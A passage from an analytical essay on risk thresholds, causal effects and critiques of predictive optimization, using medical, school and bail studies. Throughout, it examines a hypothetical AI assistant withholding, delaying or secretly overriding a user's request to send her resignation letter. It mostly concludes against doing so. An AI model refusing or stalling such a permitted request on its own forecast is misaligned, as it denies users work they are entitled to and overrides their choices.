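Suppose an override makes a person better off by B if she would otherwise have had the bad outcome, and worse off by C if she would have been fine. If her chance of the bad outcome is p, the expected gain is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. The override does more good than harm, on average, only if

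pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

This is the threshold model that two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, developed for medical treatment. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply it to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that 95% of women with an undetected cancer will die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so B is 80. About 5% of women who have an unnecessary operation suffer a serious complication, so C is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/85, or about 6%, at which the model catches 98% of the cancers. A threshold of 31% gave the fewest mistakes in their data, but at that threshold the model catches only 88% of the cancers, because counting mistakes treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

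In the resignation case, p is 0.8 when the assistant knows only the user's broad profile. Withholding the letter is then worth it only if 0.8B is more than 0.2C, so C must be less than four times B. Once the assistant takes account of the user's savings and job offer, p falls to 0.45, and C must be less than about 0.8 times B. A rule of withholding letters at 80% or above is right only if wrongly withholding a letter is exactly four times as bad as rightly withholding one is good. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 91%.

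All of this assumes that withholding the letter prevents the worse year. If she would be just as unhappy in her old job, B is zero and no forecast, however high, justifies withholding the letter.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

Somebody has to choose B and C, but researchers often don't. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked whether using the model would do more good than harm for only seven of the 167 suicide models. For all seven, the developers chose a threshold by looking at the results instead of first deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be.

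A company that chooses B and C for its users may weigh them badly, because a death after a missed warning could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity, while most people who are wrongly flagged will never complain. Spittal and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, where staff can become preoccupied with avoiding blame. Avoiding blame may be a good reason for a company to be careful, but it can't count towards B if the override is meant to be for the user's own good.

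Wynants and colleagues think that patients' views of the harms ultimately matter more than doctors', and that a calibrated risk estimate is useful partly because it lets patients set their own thresholds. The assistant could likewise tell the user about the 80% and let her decide. If it withholds the letter instead, it uses its own values for B and C, and she has just given it some evidence that hers are different.

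It is also unclear whether C should include the affront of being overruled. Suppose the user would lose 1 point of life satisfaction by resigning if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the assistant deprives her of a new job worth 3 points. The threshold is 75%, so a forecast of 80% passes. Now suppose she also minds being overruled, which lowers her life satisfaction by a quarter of a point.

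It would be a mistake to add this only to C, because the assistant overrules her whether or not the forecast is right. If the affront is A, a correct override gains B − A and a mistaken one costs C + A, so the threshold becomes

(C + A) ÷ (B + C)

In this example the threshold is 3.25/4, or 81%, so a forecast of 80% no longer passes. If A is larger than B, no forecast could justify the override.

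Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has side effects for everyone who takes it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive a threshold equal to the treatment's harm divided by its benefit to people who have the disease. They weight the harm by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease, so the threshold doubles if she minds the side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed.

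Counting the affront as a harm has the odd result that the formula would favour secret overrides, though. If the assistant hid what it had done and she never found out, she wouldn't feel affronted and A would be zero. A welfarist could reply that users would eventually discover the practice and stop trusting the assistant. Fahmy would presumably say that secrecy makes the override worse, and that the wrong of overruling someone doesn't depend on how much she minds.

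### Milder actions

A weak forecast can justify an action that does little harm when the forecast is wrong. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* calculates how often flags must be right for a programme in American primary care to be worth its cost. Follow-up contact was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of the patients flagged would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the figure was 1.7%. The 5.4% in Simon's study is well above both, although it comes from mental health clinics. It would still be a very poor reason to keep someone in hospital against her will.

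But these thresholds are about value for money, and a patient can decline a phone call or a course of therapy. They don't show that a 1% risk justifies overriding anyone's wishes. Even mild responses cause problems when there are enough of them. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, which defends the use of such tools, acknowledges that many false positives can lead to "alarm fatigue", where staff stop paying attention to warnings. Users who keep getting helpline numbers they don't need might start ignoring them too, or stop telling the assistant how they feel.

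Spittal and colleagues suggest offering proven treatments to everyone who comes to hospital after harming themselves, instead of flagging some of them. An assistant could likewise avoid setting a threshold by showing its figures to every user who is about to resign and then sending their resignation letter.

Reversible actions are harder to assess. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of medical AI, recommends that anyone setting a threshold specify whether the action can be undone. Suppose the assistant holds the letter until Monday. If the user would have been fine, she loses only 0.1 points from the delay, provided the new employer will wait. But B also shrinks, because she may still send the letter on Monday. If one user in five changes her mind, B falls from 1 to 0.2. The threshold is then 0.1/0.3, or 33%, so the assistant would delay the letter even for a user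 with a forecast of 45%.

The affront may not shrink in proportion. If she minds a delay as much as an outright refusal, A is still 0.25, which is more than B, so the assistant should never delay the letter. If she minds it only a fifth as much, the threshold is 50%. A developer who defends an override as mild therefore also has to show that it would still do some good.

### A second look

Pauker and Kassirer's full model, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), has two thresholds for a patient's risk of disease. A doctor should do nothing if the risk is below the lower threshold, order a test if it is between the two, and treat the patient if it is above the higher one. An AI company could similarly use a flag as a reason to look again rather than to act.

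In the ChatGPT example, suppose that human reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations and confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. They would confirm 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so 71% of the confirmed flags would be right, up from 12% before review. However, the two stages would miss 285 of the 1,500 people who showed signs of suicidal intent, compared with 150 for the detector alone. Each week, for every million users, strangers would also read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who had shown no such signs.

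The improvement also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the detector. If a novelist's draft suicide note fools the detector, it might fool a hurried reviewer too. Reviewers can also help much more with judging what a user is saying now than with predicting what she will do later. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, clinicians' forecasts of which patients would attempt suicide had an AUC of 0.67 over one month and 0.60 over six. Models that combined health records with patients' survey answers did better. They could identify two-thirds of the patients who attempted suicide within a month, and about 30% of the patients they flagged did so. The high base rate helped, since about 13% of all the patients attempted suicide in that month.

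In the resignation case, the easiest second look is to ask the user about her circumstances. Suppose again that a correct override gains 1 point and a mistaken one loses 3, leaving out the affront. Among the 1,000 past users with her broad profile, withholding every letter would gain 800 points for the people who would have done worse and lose 600 for the others, a net gain of 200. If the assistant first asked about savings and job offers, and sent only the letters of the 200 people who had both, it would gain 710 points and lose 270, a net gain of 440. The user's letter would be one of the 200 it sent.

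## Predicting an outcome versus predicting the effect of intervening

These gains are real only if keeping a letter prevents a worse year. Records of people who resigned can't establish that, because they don't show what happens to people who stay.

Suppose the developer finds another 1,000 people with the user's broad profile who wanted to resign but stayed, and 750 of them were also less satisfied a year later. Perhaps their industry was in decline, or people often want to quit at the start of a bad period that would continue whether they stayed or left. If the two groups are comparable, withholding the letter lowers the chance of a worse year only from 80% to 75%. The 80% prediction is as accurate as before, but the assistant can't prevent most of the bad outcomes it predicts by withholding the letter.

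Comparable groups are hard to find. Most people who stay in a job stay because they like it, and perhaps only 40% of them have a worse year. Comparing them with the people who resigned would make withholding letters look eight times as effective as it is, since withholding the user's letter won't make her like her job. The surest way to get comparable groups is a randomized trial, in which the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to send each letter. Everyone in both groups would then have asked to resign, and apart from whether their letters were sent, the groups would differ only by chance.

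Effects are also harder to measure than outcomes. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference is about 1 to 9 points, which is wider than the interval for the 80% figure. With 200 people in each group, the interval for the difference would include zero.

### Why nobody sees the effect on one person

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to the same person under the action not taken. If the assistant withholds the letter, the user's counterfactual outcome is the year she would have had after resigning. The effect of withholding it is the difference between that year and the one she actually lives through. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that such an effect cannot be observed even after the outcome is known. In a year, the user will know how satisfied she is, but neither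 she nor the assistant will know whether withholding the letter helped her.

The developer can estimate an average effect by comparing groups, but very different effects on individuals can produce the same average. Each user belongs to one of four types, and the last two columns show the two most extreme mixtures of these types that fit the figures.

| If she resigns | If she stays | Withholding the letter | Per 100 users, least harm | Per 100 users, most harm |
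|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse | worse | changes nothing | 75 | 55 |
| worse | not worse | helps | 5 | 25 |
| not worse | worse | harms | 0 | 20 |
| not worse | not worse | changes nothing | 20 | 0 |

To derive these numbers, let h be the number of users per 100 whom withholding the letter harms.

- Of the 75 who do worse if they stay, h would have been fine if they had resigned, so 75 − h do worse either way.
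- Of the 80 who do worse if they resign, 75 − h do worse either way, so withholding the letter helps the other h + 5.
- Of the 20 who are fine if they resign, h do worse if they stay, so 20 − h are fine either way.

None of these numbers can be negative, so h is between 0 and 20. Withholding the letter therefore harms between 0% and 20% of such users and helps between 5% and 25%. For at least three-quarters of them, it makes no difference or makes things worse.

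A perfect trial with a million users wouldn't narrow these ranges. It would establish the 80% and the 75% exactly, but it would show only one of each participant's two outcomes, so every value of h from 0 to 20 would produce the same results.

Assuming that withholding a letter never harms anyone would narrow them, because h would then be zero and the assistant would help exactly 5% of users. But that assumption is hard to believe when withholding a letter keeps people in jobs they want to leave.

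More information about the users could also help. Suppose that 75% of those who stayed did worse, whether or not they had savings and another offer. Of the 200 who resigned with both, only 45% did worse, so withholding their letters would raise their chance of a worse year by 30 points. Withholding must therefore harm at least 60 of them, or 6% of the original 1,000. The range for harm across the whole group shrinks to between 6% and 20%. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) argues that estimated effects depend on the comparison group, just as forecasts do. Here the average benefit of five points comes entirely from the other 800 people, and the user is in the group that withholding hurts.

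### Whether hidden effects should guide decisions

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, think decision-makers should consider how many people an action helps and how many it harms, even when they can only estimate a range for each number. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. A policy-maker could treat these possibilities as equivalent, but Mueller and Pearl think a patient shouldn't. If the drug also relieved pain, everyone would want it in the first case, but in the second, people with bearable pain would be afraid to take it.

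It isn't obvious that the patient should be frightened. If she can't tell which group she belongs to, her chance of dying in both cases is 10%, with or without the drug.

Mueller and Pearl's better argument is that people's choices can show which group they belong to. In their main example, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive in a trial if they get a drug, and 21% survive if they don't. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who avoid it.

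Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). This equals the survival rate on the drug in the trial, so the men who avoid the drug would all have died on it. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). This equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so the men who choose it would all have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while the trial alone showed only an average gain of 28 percentage points.

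Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor can ask a man in this example whether he wants the drug, she should do what he wants, and she doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals to see why. If she can't ask, she should give it to everyone, and 49% will survive. A doctor who considered causing a death three times as bad as failing to prevent one would treat nobody, because three times 21 is more than 49. Only 21% of her patients would survive. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

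They also doubt that the method would often be usable, since it requires the people in the trial to be like the people choosing freely, and trial participants rarely resemble other patients.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove a more general version of the point about asking. If data of these two kinds show that a treatment harms some people, they also show that it does more harm than good on average, either among people who would choose it or among those who would refuse it. Comparing averages within those two groups will therefore detect harm whenever Mueller and Pearl's method does.

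Both sides thus treat a person's own choice as evidence about what would be good for her. The assistant has this evidence, because the user has asked it to send her resignation letter. It therefore needs the average effect of withholding the letter among people who want to resign. An average over everyone with her job and salary could be badly wrong.

There is still disagreement about whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), use an example to argue against the idea that it is. A player can keep a six-chamber revolver or switch to a seven-chamber one, each loaded with one live round. If the two outcomes are independent, switching saves 6 players in 42 and kills 5 in 42 who would otherwise have lived. If a life saved by switching counted only half as much as a life lost by it, the player should keep the six-chamber revolver,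 which is absurd because that gun is more likely to kill the player.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can support a sensible decision in another setting. Suppose 86% of arrestees avoid rearrest before trial if a judge imposes cash bail, and 83% do if the judge releases them. Again assuming independence, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm done by state coercion than to the crimes it prevents. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences rank what would have happened as well as what did.

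*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that comparing treatments two at a time by how many people each harms can produce a circular ranking. In its invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, but giving no treatment is better than giving weak antibiotics. An assistant that could send, delay or refuse a letter might end up with a similarly circular ranking. Koch and colleagues agree that this can happen when the ranking depends on which options are available, and describe a version that avoids it.

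An override seems more like bail than roulette, because the assistant interferes with someone who has made a choice. Withholding letters from everyone with the broad profile causes h worse years and prevents h + 5. If the assistant counts a worse year it causes as three times as bad as one it prevents, withholding the letters is right only if h + 5 is more than 3h, so h must be below 2.5. But the data on savings and job offers put h at 6 or more.

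Dawid and Senn's approach would ignore h and compare average outcomes within each group the assistant can identify. It would favour withholding the letters of the 800 people who lack savings, an offer or both, and sending the other 200. The assistant would send the user's letter under either approach, and neither treats the 80% by itself as a reason to withhold it.

### Which students to remind

Organizations often direct help to the people with the worst predicted outcomes, partly because they can predict outcomes from old records without running an experiment. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared this practice with directing help to the people it would affect most.

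Two trials by the City University of New York and the behavioural design organization ideas42 covered more than 53,000 students. The 2017 trial included 25,167 community college students who hadn't yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. A random half received texts and emails urging them to renew by 30 June, and the rest received only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

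Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should have chosen in 2017 if it could have reminded only half of them. The original reminders had gone out at random, so the researchers could test each rule for choosing students without trying it on new ones. Among the students a rule would have selected, they compared those who had received reminders with those who hadn't.

To predict effects, they used a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides students by facts such as age and grades to find groups in which the reminders' effects varied in size. They always tested its predictions on students whose data it hadn't used. For each rule, the table shows the gain it would have achieved as a share of the gain from reminding everyone.

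| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| a random half | 50% |
| the half least likely to renew on their own | less than a third |
| the half with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| the half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing recipients at random. Athey and colleagues think these students were unlikely to renew even with a reminder, whereas a text message could be enough for students who were already close to renewing.

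The simpler model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same amount. If it doubles them, a 50% chance of renewing rises to 67%, but a 5% chance rises only to about 10%. The model therefore predicts the largest gains for students whose chances are near the middle. It probably did better than the causal forest because the effects were small and hard to measure, and the forest's estimates exaggerated the differences between students.

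People with the worst predicted outcomes sometimes benefit more from an intervention than others do. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* cites Swiss data in which job training tended to help people at high risk of long-term unemployment more than others. A forecast of who will stay unemployed, or who will miss a deadline, can't show whether the people at high risk would benefit more or less than others from help.

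The reminders were also unusually safe. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that they discouraged anyone from renewing, so a bad rule for choosing whom to remind would only have wasted reminders. But an assistant that overrides the wrong users can leave them worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that had predicted since 2012 whether each middle school student would graduate from high school on time. The system labelled students as low, moderate or high risk so that schools could help the high-risk group first.

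The forecasts were fairly good. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80. The system underestimated students' chances of graduating but ranked them in roughly the right order.

Perdomo and colleagues used the system's cutoff to test whether the labels helped. A student received a high-risk label if her forecast chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below the cutoff were nearly alike, so any jump in graduation rates at that point probably came from the label. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

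Among 1,888 students close to the line, receiving a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% range was −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points, with a range of −2.7 to 7.1. Neither result applies to students far from the line, including those with the worst forecasts.

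It is also unclear what the schools did with the labels. According to Liu and colleagues, the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. If the labels had no effect, that may be because tutoring and counselling didn't work or because the schools didn't offer them.

Perdomo and colleagues question whether the state needed individual forecasts. Once they knew a student's school and district, facts such as test scores improved the forecasts only slightly. They argue that directing help to schools with low graduation rates would work just as well, assuming that help is equally effective for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. The financial-aid experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the reminders helped students with the worst forecasts the least.

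### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, because a school that acts on it well will prevent the predicted dropout. Acting on a forecast can therefore make a useful predictor look inaccurate, and can also make a harmful one look good.

Zezulka and Genin describe a model, based on a study in Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others, which was correct, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to admit only high-risk patients, it would have sent people with asthma home and more of them would have died, making the low forecast wrong.

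The hospital would have noticed the deaths, but a self-fulfilling forecast is harder to detect. If an employment office uses a model to predict who will stay unemployed and then denies those people training, more of them will stay unemployed, and the model will seem accurate.

The usual measures of a model's accuracy can look good even when acting on its predictions harms patients. In an invented example, a hospital treats 200 patients, and a model puts 100 of them at high risk and 100 at low risk. With treatment, 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die, which gives the model an AUC of 0.71. The hospital then decides that treating high-risk patients is futile and stops treating them. Among the next 200 patients, 80 of the high-risk group and 20 of the low-risk group die. The AUC rises to 0.80, although the decision caused 20 more deaths. If the developer updates the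 model with the new results, it will forecast an 80% risk for the high-risk group and be perfectly calibrated too.

Suppose the hospital had instead given the high-risk patients extra care, and only 20 of them had died. Using the model to save 40 people would have lowered its AUC to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Calibration can mislead in the same way. If a forecast of a 60% risk of death is correct before a hospital starts acting on it and remains correct for similar patients afterwards, the hospital's actions haven't changed that group's death rate.

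Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what will happen under each option. In the resignation case, the assistant would tell the user that 80% of people with her broad profile do worse if they resign and 75% do worse if they stay. The 80% figure alone would make resigning look like the cause of the trouble. With both figures, she can decide whether the five-point difference matters more to her than getting away from her manager. People who disagree about whether the assistant may interfere could still accept both figures.

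### What the assistant never learns

An assistant that withholds the resignation letters of everyone with the user's profile gets almost no new records of what happens when such people resign, so it lacks the evidence it would need to correct its prediction. If the job market improved and only 50% of them would now do worse, the assistant would still rely on the old figure of 80%. A few users would print their letters and hand them in anyway, but people that determined may not be typical.

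The developer could easily find the records the assistant does collect reassuring. Of every 100 users it blocks, about 75 will have a worse year, which looks close to the forecast of 80%, even though that forecast was for what would happen if they resigned. The developer might also count the other 25 as people the assistant saved, when as many as 20 of them might have been fine even if they had resigned.

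The assistant's records show only one of its two kinds of mistake. They include the bad year that follows when it sends a resignation letter the user regrets, but not what a user lost when it blocked her from resigning and she would have flourished in a new job. A developer who responded only to recorded mistakes would keep making the assistant stricter.

The developer could estimate the average effect of withholding letters, though not the effect on any one user, by sending a random sample of the letters that the assistant would otherwise withhold. This is easier to justify than withholding letters at random, since the people in the sample get what they asked for.

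If that seemed too risky, the developer could copy the Wisconsin study and compare users whose forecasts fall just above and just below the 80% threshold. But with 1,888 students, that study could only estimate the effect to within a range almost 14 points wide. If users' outcomes varied about as much, the developer would need roughly 14,000 people that close to the threshold to measure a five-point effect to within 2.5 points.

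## The case against predictive optimization and the replies to it

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor and two colleagues argue that developers should have to produce evidence of this kind before using forecasts about individuals to make important decisions. They contend that a whole class of decision-making systems fails to deliver what its developers promise.

Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning, predict a future outcome, and make decisions about individuals based on the prediction. They illustrate this with college admissions. A college meets all three conditions if it uses machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet them, because it isn't using machine learning. If it trains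 a model to copy its admissions officers' past decisions, the model imitates judgments and doesn't predict an outcome. If it ranks high schools and admits students from the best ones, it isn't deciding about individuals.

They searched 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and other documents for real cases and found 47 potential examples. They chose eight that are widely used and have serious consequences.

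| System | Decision | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether to release a defendant before trial | risk if released | rearrest or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | whether to investigate a family | child maltreatment | foster care or repeated referrals |
| HireVue | whom to interview or hire | job performance | a measure such as sales |
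| EAB Navigate | which students to help | dropping out | varies, e.g. enrolment next autumn |
| Upstart | whether to lend, and at what rate | creditworthiness | repayment or future salary |
| Facebook | whether to request a welfare check | suicide risk | whether someone was assessed as high-risk |
| Optum ImpactPro | which patients get extra care | medical need | healthcare costs |
| Velogica | whether to insure a life, and at what price | insurance risk | death or a lapsed policy |

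They make seven objections to such systems:

1. An accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision.
2. The model predicts a stand-in for what the institution cares about.
3. The people it is used on differ from those in its training data.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the model can't fix this.
6. People can't effectively challenge the decisions.
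7. People change their behaviour to get better scores.

In a 2023 draft, the researchers called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". The final version says instead that predictive optimization fails on its own terms, which in the draft meant falling short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy about it. This criticism applies less to the final wording, since anyone can check a developer's claims without a theory of legitimate power. But the final wording is also a weaker charge, because a system could do everything its developer promised and it could still be illegitimate to let it overrule anyone.

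### Facebook's suicide prediction system

In 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people who might be suicidal. Keyword searches worked poorly because they also caught people complaining that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. Facebook's engineers trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, along with reviewers' decisions about those posts (Facebook, 2018). The model scores a new post by its similarity to posts that reviewers had judged to express suicidal thoughts. The score also depends on the time of day and the comments, since "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgent danger than "Call anytime". Posts with high scores go to a human reviewer.

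Card (2018) says in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the model at first flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers. It improved when engineers trained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had cleared. A reviewer who thinks someone is at risk can show that person helpline numbers, and Facebook may contact local authorities if the danger seems imminent.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 of these welfare checks in a month. A year later, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that the system was prompting about ten a day outside Europe, where Facebook hadn't introduced it. A product manager quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Using Artificial Intelligence To Help Prevent Suicide* said the AI was more accurate than users' own reports, but Wang and colleagues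 found no published accuracy figures.

A welfare check is an override, because Facebook reports a user to the authorities for her own good without asking her. The check can also endanger her. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that people with untreated mental illness are sixteen times more likely than others to be killed in encounters with the police.

It isn't clear that this system is predictive optimization. Its engineers trained it on reviewers' judgments, and Wang and colleagues exclude automated essay grading from their definition because it, too, is trained on human judgments. The system also detects distress that someone has already expressed rather than forecasting a later suicide. Most of the seven objections still apply to it, so those objections seem to depend less on predicting the future than Wang and colleagues suggest.

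### Proxies and unfamiliar populations

Institutions often can't measure what they care about, so their models predict something else. ImpactPro used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can't easily get to a doctor and costs her insurer $3,000 a year, while the other costs $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rate the second patient as far needier. Less is often spent on Black patients in the United States than on equally ill white patients, so ImpactPro underestimated Black patients' relative need.

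Facebook's model learned to predict what reviewers would decide. If reviewers tended to clear people who hid their distress behind jokes, the model would learn to clear them too, and it would still look accurate when engineers compared its results with the reviewers' decisions. In the resignation case, the stand-in is how the user rates her life after a year. If she is willing to put up with a hard first year to change careers, the forecast could predict her rating correctly and still be wrong about what is good for her.

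A model can also fail when it is used on a new population. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial risk tool, from 1.5 million cases in about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. When reoffending is rarer, a smaller share of the people flagged as risky would reoffend, so judges in those places who follow the tool's usual thresholds will detain too many people.

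Sometimes the records leave out people the model will be used on. Upstart has repayment records only for people who got loans, and HireVue trains its models on people the employer has already hired. Facebook's data probably overrepresented English speakers and users with many friends. Someone with few friends is less likely to have her posts reported and gets fewer of the worried comments that the model relies on.

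### Unequal errors

Suppose a calibrated model gives every student either an 80% or a 20% chance of dropping out. The higher forecast goes to 500 students in one group of 1,000 and to 200 students in another group of the same size.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who drop out | 500 | 320 |
| Students who stay | 500 | 680 |
| Stayers wrongly given the 80% forecast | 100 (20%) | 40 (6%) |
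| Dropouts wrongly given the 20% forecast | 100 (20%) | 160 (50%) |

A student who would have stayed is more than three times as likely to get the higher forecast if she is in the first group. Dropouts in the second group are more likely to miss help than those in the first. No developer can remove both gaps and keep the forecasts calibrated unless the forecasts are perfect or the groups have the same dropout rate.

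At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, EAB Navigate labelled Black women high-risk at 2.8 times the rate of white women, and Black men at 3.9 times the rate of white men. Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether its errors are unequal, because it hasn't released data on who gets welfare checks. Wang and colleagues think the best remedy often lies outside the model. For example, a court can remind defendants of their hearings instead of jailing the ones who seem likely to forget.

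The trade-off in the table isn't peculiar to machine learning, though. A guidance counsellor with calibrated hunches would face it too. Wang and colleagues reply that human decision-makers keep arguing about what is fair, whereas a model applies one fixed answer to everyone.

### Appeals and gaming

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know what data the institution used and why it reached its conclusion, and she needs someone to review her case. This takes staff, but developers sell these systems partly as a way to save on staff. Wang and colleagues judge that none of the eight systems offers adequate appeals. A glitch in the Allegheny tool gave some families the wrong scores, which they couldn't correct because they didn't know about the problem. In the Netherlands, officials using an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the prime minister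 and his cabinet to resign. Facebook's users couldn't opt out of welfare checks, and an appeal is of little use after the police have arrived.

People also adapt to being scored. One COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and most could guess which answer would help them. A proposed American scheme would have given kidneys to the patients expected to gain the most years of life. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys stopped working at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys. Institutions game forecasts too. Mount Saint Mary's used dropout predictions to push out students who were likely to leave, so that its graduation rate would stay high.

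On Facebook, people could maliciously report someone's harmless posts as suicidal. More worryingly, users who know about the system might stop writing about suicidal thoughts, in which case the model couldn't detect those thoughts and their friends wouldn't read about them.

### Why developers should carry the burden of proof

Wang and colleagues argue that the objections arise from steps every developer has to take, such as choosing what to predict and gathering past cases. They therefore expect new systems to have the same problems, and they don't think campaigners should have to prove this again for each one. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer before deploying a system. Developers have more to justify when the stakes are high, when people have little choice about being subject to the system, and when it imposes something on them instead of offering them an opportunity. A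 travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements is also using predictive optimization, but it has little to justify.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports some support for each of its seven objections in all eight of its cases, but it marks the evidence as concrete in only 22 of the 56 combinations. The rest of the evidence is partial or circumstantial, in part because companies disclose so little. Their secrecy is a good reason to demand answers from developers, but it doesn't show that the objections are correct.

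They propose four alternatives:

- **Fixing particular flaws:** a developer could measure the effects of decisions or use a model simple enough for people to understand.
- **Changing the institution:** it could make the resource less scarce, so that it doesn't have to ration it.
- **Partial lotteries:** a college could draw at random from all the applicants who meet a minimum standard.
- **Public categories:** when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. Everyone could understand the order and argue about it.

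Most of these alternatives are ways to allocate something scarce. Resignations aren't scarce, so an assistant has the simpler alternative of sending the resignation letter.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that an important class of decisions doesn't require knowledge of cause and effect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because everyone knows what an umbrella does and taking one doesn't affect the weather.

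Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Patients need months to recover, so an operation is largely wasted on someone who dies within the year. They calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four such people would lose an operation for each futile one avoided, and that the model doesn't consider whether patients would take the chance. But the patients who received those operations instead would be more likely to live long enough to benefit, so the proposal could do good overall even though most of the people it turned away would have survived.

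Wang and colleagues say they found no real-world problem in which a forecast alone identifies the best intervention. That may be true, but a forecast sometimes establishes one effect of an intervention. A defendant in jail can't skip a hearing, so his chance of skipping it if released is also the amount by which jail reduces that risk. The forecast doesn't cover jail's other effects on him.

Withholding a resignation letter differs from taking an umbrella because sending the letter would change the year the assistant is predicting, and nobody knows in advance that staying in the job would be better.

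### Whether people and fixed rules do better

An algorithm's defenders can accept all seven objections and still ask what would replace it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that an algorithm could help judges reduce crime while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They concluded that judges were reacting to noise as if it were informative. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the return on public money spent on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. The estimated return was infinite in all four areas, meaning large benefits at no net cost to the government. But they want more research and careful evaluation, and don't take their results as a reason to expand these particular programmes.

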